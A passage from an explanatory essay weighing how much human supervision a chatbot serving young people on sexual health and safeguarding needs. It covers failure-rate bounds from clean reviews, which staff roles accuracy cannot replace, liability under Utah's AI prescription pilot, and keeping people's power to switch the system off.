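Restarting the count of clean reviews after every update would make it almost impossible to reduce supervision. A service that changes its model every six months and reviews 50 conversations a week never gets beyond 1,300 clean reviews, which leaves the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.23%. The service can save some work by putting questions from old conversations to the new model and having clinicians read only the answers that differ in substance. This quickly shows whether the model has got worse at familiar questions. It is less useful for long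 conversations, because a different first answer would have led the young person to write something else.

### What evidence could and couldn't replace

Evidence that a chatbot is accurate can justify reducing human work done mainly to catch wrong answers, but it is much less relevant to work that would be needed even if every answer were right.

| Work | Could better answers make it unnecessary? |
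|---|---|
| Approving routine factual answers before users see them | Yes, with enough clean reviews on each topic |
| Reading every answer afterwards | Mostly, but staff should keep reading random samples and dangerous topics |
| Being available when a young person asks for someone | No |
| Deciding whom to tell about possible abuse | No |
| Taking responsibility for harm | No |

Prior approval of routine answers is the best place to start. If a nurse has approved thousands of answers about how to take the pill and almost never changes anything important, her time may be more useful elsewhere. The service should first plant some errors among the drafts to check that she is still reading them carefully. If she catches them, it can send routine answers without her approval, keep her approval for questions that depend on a user's medical history, and use the hours saved to make her available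 in the evening.

A service should relax one kind of supervision at a time. If it ended prior approval and halved its random reviews in the same week, more mistakes would reach users and staff would be less likely to find them.

A nurse whom young people can reach can do things a chatbot can't, such as examine a girl, fit a contraceptive implant or go with her to a difficult appointment. Some young people also want to talk to a person even when the chatbot's advice is good. As the chatbot's answers improve, fewer people should need staff for factual questions, so the same staff could spend longer with those who want someone to listen.

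Safeguarding decisions often depend on information from outside the chat. A chatbot may detect that a boy is afraid of his stepfather, but staff at his school may know that his mother has just left home, or that an aunt lives nearby. Someone has to decide whom to ring, and the law often requires particular people to report abuse.

**Responsibility for harm** doesn't require a person to read every answer. In Utah, a licensed doctor's name is on every AI-issued prescription, even if the doctor has only set the rules the software follows. Companies must carry insurance or cover claims themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. This last rule addresses a problem Mello raised about Doctronic's original terms, which disclaimed liability, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

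Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't worked out whether to hold the company behind a chatbot responsible as they would a doctor, mostly because nobody has asked them to. A youth service that reduces supervision should decide beforehand who will investigate a complaint, tell the family what went wrong and pay compensation.

### Could software take over the rest?

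Getting users to a clinic takes more than better answers, but it may not always need a person. AI systems can already carry out tasks, so a chatbot might book a girl's appointment, remind her to go and ask afterwards whether she went. Some young people avoid services because they fear being judged, and they might prefer this to a call from a nurse. A service could offer both and see which gets more people to a clinic. It would still need a nurse at the clinic, but perhaps fewer staff to help users get there.

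Software might also improve safeguarding. Levenson imagines AI reviewing recordings of therapy sessions for signs of suicide risk that the therapist missed, since therapists rarely have anyone checking their work after training. If that worked well, he asks whether any client would want a therapist who worked without it. A similar system could combine a pupil's messages with attendance records and earlier concerns, and recommend whom to call. It might be more consistent than a tired counsellor, but it would need far more private information about pupils.

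Evidence about such decisions would build up slowly, because serious cases are rare. The school counsellor in Putnam County counted 19 severe alerts in most of a school year. If software had made the right decision in all 19, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 15%. If 200 schools each had 19 such alerts and the software decided all 3,800 correctly, that upper limit would fall below 0.1%. But reviewers would first have to agree on the right decision in each case and find out what happened to the child afterwards.

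Lawmakers could also change who is responsible. ABC News reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Utah officials have suggested studying a "digital residency", in which the state would monitor an AI system during a period of training, as hospitals do with new doctors. A regulator could withdraw a licence from an AI system that harmed people, and an insurer could compensate them, but neither could explain to a family in person why nobody had called.

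Greely would accept AI providing direct care without human involvement if the evidence were good enough, but he thinks people must still decide whether and how to use it. His reason is political, so a lower error rate wouldn't change his view. In a school, this would mean that staff and parents could still switch the chatbot off, even if it made fewer mistakes than the counsellor.
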